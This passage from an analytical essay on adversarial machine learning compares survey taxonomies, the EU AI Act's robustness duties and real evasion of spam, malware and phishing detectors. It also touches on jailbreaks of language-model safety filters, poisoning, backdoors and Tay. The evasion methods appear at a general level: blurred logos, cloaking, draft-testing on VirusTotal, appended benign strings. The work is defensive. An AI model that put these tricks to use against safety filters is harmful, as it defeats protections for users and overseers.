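| Model to data | Reconstructing training examples, or finding out whether a given example was among them |
| Model to model | Copying a model by querying it |

Their main claim is that these attacks affect one another, so defenders shouldn't study them separately. Poisoning can make it easier to find out which examples a model trained on. An attacker who has copied a model can use the copy to design adversarial examples, as the spammer does with a surrogate. Attacks can also hinder each other, and in one study a backdoor made a model harder to copy.

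Wang and Luan say that earlier surveys usually treat one kind of attack in isolation. This is true of the six surveys in their comparison table, but the table omits Papernot and colleagues' 2016 survey, which covered poisoning, evasion, training-data recovery and model copying. Wang and Luan's survey is new mainly because it focuses on foundation models and draws links between attacks.

They deliberately give little space to classical adversarial examples, which other surveys cover at length, but they do cover watermark removal, which is also an evasion problem. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that marks, for example, a text as machine-written. To remove it, the attacker maximises the chance that a watermark detector finds nothing, while keeping the result similar to the original and the resources used below a limit. Paraphrasing is one of the methods used for text.

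### Where the surveys differ

Suppose a spammer knows the toy filter's five words and its counting rule, but not its training messages or weights. The spammer collects similar mail and trains a surrogate on it. This attacker has a different name under each of three surveys' definitions.

| Survey | Name for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | White box, because the attacker knows something about the model |
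| Biggio and Roli | Grey box, because the attacker knows the features and algorithm but not the rest |
| Cinà and colleagues | Black box, because the attacker works through a surrogate |

A claim that a detector resists "black-box attacks" therefore means little unless its maker lists what the attacker knew. "Adversarial training" can be similarly confusing, because it normally means a defence, but Biggio and Roli also use "adversarial training examples" for poisoned data.

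The surveys also differ in how useful they are to someone who runs a malware detector. Biggio and Roli give the most attention to security data and discuss what an attacker can change in a file without breaking it. Cinà and colleagues concentrate on images, and Wang and Luan cover images, language, audio and graphs.

The surveys cover privacy attacks unevenly for a different reason. Biggio and Roli include them in their table of attacks but refer the reader elsewhere for details, because their subject is classification errors. Papernot and colleagues treat them at length, including *model extraction*, in which the attacker works out a model's parameters from its outputs. If the toy filter returned its sums, five messages of one word each would reveal all five weights. Extraction is usually harder when the model returns only a label. For a detector, such an attack is often a step towards evasion,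 so a survey that omits extraction also omits part of the threat to accuracy.

The sharpest disagreement concerns language models. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to disregard its safety rules. Wang and Luan group jailbreaks with poisoning because in both cases data affect a model. Under the older division, a jailbreak belongs with evasion because the attacker changes only the input, not the training data or the model. The older division is more useful to a defender because removing suspicious examples from the training data can stop a poisoning attack but not a later jailbreak.

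The fit is imperfect because a language model produces text, which may have no single correct answer to compare it with. The fit is close when the developer puts a filter in front of the model to block dangerous requests, because that filter is a detector with two labels and a disguised request that gets through is a false negative.

### The vocabulary in European law

The same terms now appear in the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants but would normally exclude an ordinary spam filter.

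Under paragraph 5, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control *data poisoning*, *model poisoning*, *adversarial examples or model evasion*, and confidentiality attacks. Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components, a route that Biggio and Roli had described for backdoors. Someone publishes a corrupted model, and other developers unknowingly build it into their products.

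The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists resilience to errors and faults separately from protection against attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns unintentional shifts in the data. In practice, as with the deepfake detectors, it can be hard to tell from a fall in accuracy which kind of change has occurred.

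Paragraph 5 lists the attacks but does not define an attacker model. It calls for solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", without specifying how many changes a system must withstand or how many queries a tester must allow. Two providers could both report tests against evasion even if one tested with an attacker who changes two features and the other with one who changes fifteen.

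As of October 2026, these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

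## What attackers do to detectors in use

Nearly all the attackers described so far were simulated. Real spammers and malware authors want to earn money with little effort, and they can stop at the first trick that works.

### Image spam, 2005–2007

In the contest over image spam that Biggio and Roli recount, for example, one side exploited a simple weakness in the other's approach at each move.

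| Who moved | What they did | Why it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers | Put the whole message in an attached picture | Text filters found no words to score |
| Defenders | Compared pictures with *hashes* (short codes computed from files) of known spam pictures, and used software to read the text in them | Spammers sent the same clearly printed picture many times |
| Spammers | Covered the pictures with random noise | Each copy had a different hash, and the software misread the text |
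| Defenders | Trained classifiers on simple visual properties | Noisy advertisements still looked unlike most pictures that people send |

A spammer who knew none of the toy filter's weights could still get the prize message through by sending it as a picture, because the filter would give the picture a sum of 0.

Spammers sent large amounts of image spam in 2006 and 2007, after which it declined. Biggio and Roli don't explain why. The visual classifiers may have made it unprofitable, or spammers may have found something cheaper, since pictures take more bandwidth than text. The episode is good evidence that spammers adapt to filters, but it doesn't show whether the visual classifiers worked, because the volume would have fallen in either case.

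### Testing drafts on public scanners

Malware developers can test their code against detectors before releasing it. VirusTotal, a public service, runs any submitted file through many antivirus products and reports which ones flag it. Saul and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that malware developers often submit early versions to such services and revise the code until nothing detects it.

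Graziano and colleagues documented similar behaviour in 2015 in *Needles in a Haystack*, a study of files submitted to a public sandbox. Some malware used in well-known targeted attacks had reached the sandbox months or years before anyone detected it in the wild. In other cases, developers were evidently testing their own programs.

A malware author can test drafts against a detector until one passes, as a spammer sends messages until one gets through. This requires no gradient or surrogate model. If the author releases only a draft that passed, the detection rate for the newly released malware is 0%, even if the detector catches 98% of the drafts.

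Testing in public also carries a risk for the author, because the service receives every draft and defenders can look for series of similar files from one submitter. Finding such series was the purpose of Graziano's study.

### A month of phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether attackers use the methods that researchers study. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

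They then obtained data from a security company whose detector classifies web pages by their appearance. It combines several image classifiers, such as one for recognising logos, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed screenshots of these uncertain pages until they had found 100 that looked like attempts at evasion, after about 4,600 pages. The other roughly 4,500 were just unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

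| Trick | Pages | Trick | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 | Stretched logo | 11 |
| Blurred logo | 23 | Several forms or images | 10 |
| Cropping | 20 | Background patterns | 8 |
| No company name | 16 | Disguised "Log in" | 6 |
| No logo | 13 | Masking | 3 |
| Different logo | 12 | | |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the company's name in a picture, and phishers have used such methods for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably didn't compute gradients, but they say only the attackers could confirm this. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they raised the question again in a conference talk.

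The way the researchers chose the pages also makes gradient attacks hard to find. Because the pages came from uncertainty sampling, analysts never saw any that the detector confidently labeled legitimate. The researchers also selected pages by eye, so they would have overlooked changes too slight to see. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample of evasive pages, finding no gradient attacks among them would show only, with 95% confidence, that such attacks make up no more than 3% of all evasive pages.

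The simple tricks were enough to make a commercial detector uncertain, but it did not necessarily miss the pages it was uncertain about. Some later work blurs this distinction. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as more than 9,000 false negatives in a month. The original study does not report how many of the pages reached a victim.

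### Whether the disguise still fools people

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots of web pages to 470 people. Half judged legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages, phishing pages altered in the laboratory, and real evasive pages from the 100 above.

Participants recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing. Inserted typing errors were the easiest laboratory alteration to notice. Participants rarely noticed a replaced background, although it changed far more of the picture. Only three of 89 explanations mentioned it, and about half of the participants who gave these explanations thought the page was legitimate.

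These results partly support the assumption of Kantarcioglu and colleagues that distorting a message loses a spammer customers. Typing errors seem to have this effect, but a new background has little or none. The comparison between real evasive pages and ordinary phishing is weaker because the two groups contained different pages from different years, and the evasive ones may have been clumsier for reasons unrelated to evasion. Participants also knew the study was about phishing, so people who meet such pages unprepared would probably do worse.

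### Getting past a whole system

Deployed classifiers are usually one of several defences. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers of defence that a spammer on Facebook has to get past.

1. *Automation*: is a script performing the action?
2. *Access*: is the account fake or stolen?
3. *Activity*: does the account behave unlike an ordinary user's, for instance by posting very fast?
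4. *Application*: is the content itself forbidden?

Most attacks in research target only the last layer. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban, a request to prove that the user is human, or no reaction. Someone who sent 9,000 test messages, as in Lowd and Meek's experiment, would probably not get past the first layer. However, this description of the design includes no figures on how much spam gets through.

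The same paper examines a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12, while the two winners finished on day 42, after watching their rivals' results. Both relied on knowledge of web pages instead of gradients. The number of queries, which researchers often use to measure the effort an attack takes, is therefore a poor measure of working time.

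Recent reports describe attackers who keep the malicious page away from the detector. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues analysed messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and that employees reported over ten months. To study them, the researchers had to build a tool that overcomes *cloaking*, where a site shows harmless content to a scanner and the phishing page to the victim. Cloaking works however robust the classifier is, because the classifier never receives the malicious input. The sample can't be used to estimate what share of phishing gets through, since it includes only messages that passed the defences and that someone then recognised.

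Gannon (2025), in *Phishing Kits Uncovered*, a report from the security company Cofense, finds that many evasion methods come built into the kits that phishers buy. One skilled kit author can thus equip many customers, so an unskilled buyer may still launch a sophisticated attack.

A disguise also needs to work only briefly, because retraining a detector a week later does not help people who have already opened the phishing page. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* cites research in which 75% of victims opened phishing pages before the pages appeared on blocklists, the lists of known bad addresses that browsers check.

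### Four reported cases

Writers on adversarial machine learning often cite the same few incidents, which differ in how well we know what happened and in what they are evidence for.

The best-documented attack on a detector in use is the 2019 bypass of Cylance's malware detector. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found that the detector was more likely to classify files as safe if they resembled a particular computer game. They appended text strings from the game to 384 malicious files, and close to 90% got past the detector. Spammers can use the same method by adding words such as "meeting" and "agenda" to make their messages look legitimate. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal but acknowledged the weakness and issued a fix. The research does not show whether criminals exploited it.

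Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier in late 2017 and early 2018 by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues had doubted that spammers could easily get users to mislabel spam, but these spammers mislabelled it themselves. Google had the data to recognise such a campaign, but outsiders can't check Bursztein's account, and he didn't say how much harm the attempts did.

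Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting abuse on Twitter within a day of its release in March 2016, after users had sent it abusive messages. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, attribute this to retraining on those messages, which would make it poisoning. But users could also tell Tay to repeat a sentence, which required no learning, and the cause of the abuse is only partly clear from public information. Tay was also not a detector, so it is at most an analogy for poisoning a spam filter.

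The accusation against Kaspersky has the weakest support. In 2015 two unnamed former employees told Reuters that the antivirus company had altered harmless files to look malicious and submitted them to scanning services, so that rival products would block the genuine versions. Kaspersky denied it. Microsoft, AVG and Avast had told Reuters earlier that unknown parties had tried to cause false positives in their products. Their statements support the claim that such attacks happened but don't identify the attackers.

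### What practitioners say

Surveys of people who build or protect machine-learning systems mostly find little concern about attacks. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 organisations about adversarial machine learning. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most didn't know how to respond and worried mainly about poisoning. Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners in 2021 and found low awareness of security and privacy threats.

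Grosse and colleagues asked 139 industrial practitioners about the attacks they had experienced, their concerns and their defences. Apruzzese and colleagues sum up the general attitude to countermeasures with one reply: "Why do so?" A later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse's group compared researchers' assumptions with real working conditions. All the kinds of attack it covered were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they can usually obtain.

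Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Five said yes when asked whether they had "encountered a security issue related to Machine learning during a project." With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 15% to 72%, even if we treat them as a random sample. The question also covers more than attacks, and some answers concerned privacy or encryption.

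Their main statistical finding is that experience in cybersecurity goes with concern about these threats. It rests on a mistake. They report a value of 0.017 for the relation between the two, but their formula gives the probability of one exact table of answers. A p-value must also include every other table that is at least as unlikely. For the table they print, it comes to about 0.8, so their data contain no evidence of the relation. (The second part of the study tested teaching exercises on 15 students and has no bearing on how often attacks happen.)

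Surveys like these measure awareness of attacks better than how often attacks occur, because a practitioner who has never looked for poisoned data will report having seen none.

### An overstated threat or an unseen one?

In July 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued on Twitter that adversarial examples deserve low priority because many more common attacks already get past detectors. He thought that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable mark. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Biggio replied that his group wanted to expose weaknesses in particular models and had never claimed to defeat a complete product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin meant mass attacks while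 researchers often have a subtle attacker in mind.

Research priorities give some support to the view that the threat is overstated. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only three stated a cost in money.

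*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both call gradient attacks on intrusion detectors impractical. Both cite Apruzzese for the lack of known cases, so neither is independent evidence of it. The 2026 paper also argues that attackers can't access a deployed model's gradients. They usually can't, but the attack on PDFrate used the gradient of a surrogate model instead. The paper's stronger argument is that network features constrain one another and that simple blind changes are much easier to make.

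The opposite interpretation is that attackers don't compute gradients because they don't need to. As long as a blurred logo confuses a detector, they have no reason to develop a more sophisticated attack, but they might if defences improved. The history of image spam only partly supports this. Spammers did change their methods when defences improved, but they switched from one simple trick to another.

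Whether an attacker uses gradients may also matter less than the debate suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. Gradients mainly help the attacker choose which changes to try, so the attack needs fewer trials. A defender who guards against only one of these methods may leave the same weakness open to the other.

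For mass attacks, the evidence supports Berlin's priorities, because defenders see many of these attacks and the ones they describe are mostly simple. For rare attacks on chosen victims, the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence, because successful attacks leave few traces. Checking random samples of the pages a detector confidently passes would reveal some of these attacks, but it would take a lot of work. If one passed page in 10,000 were such an attack, analysts would have to inspect about 30,000 pages for a 95% chance of including one, and they would still have to recognise it.
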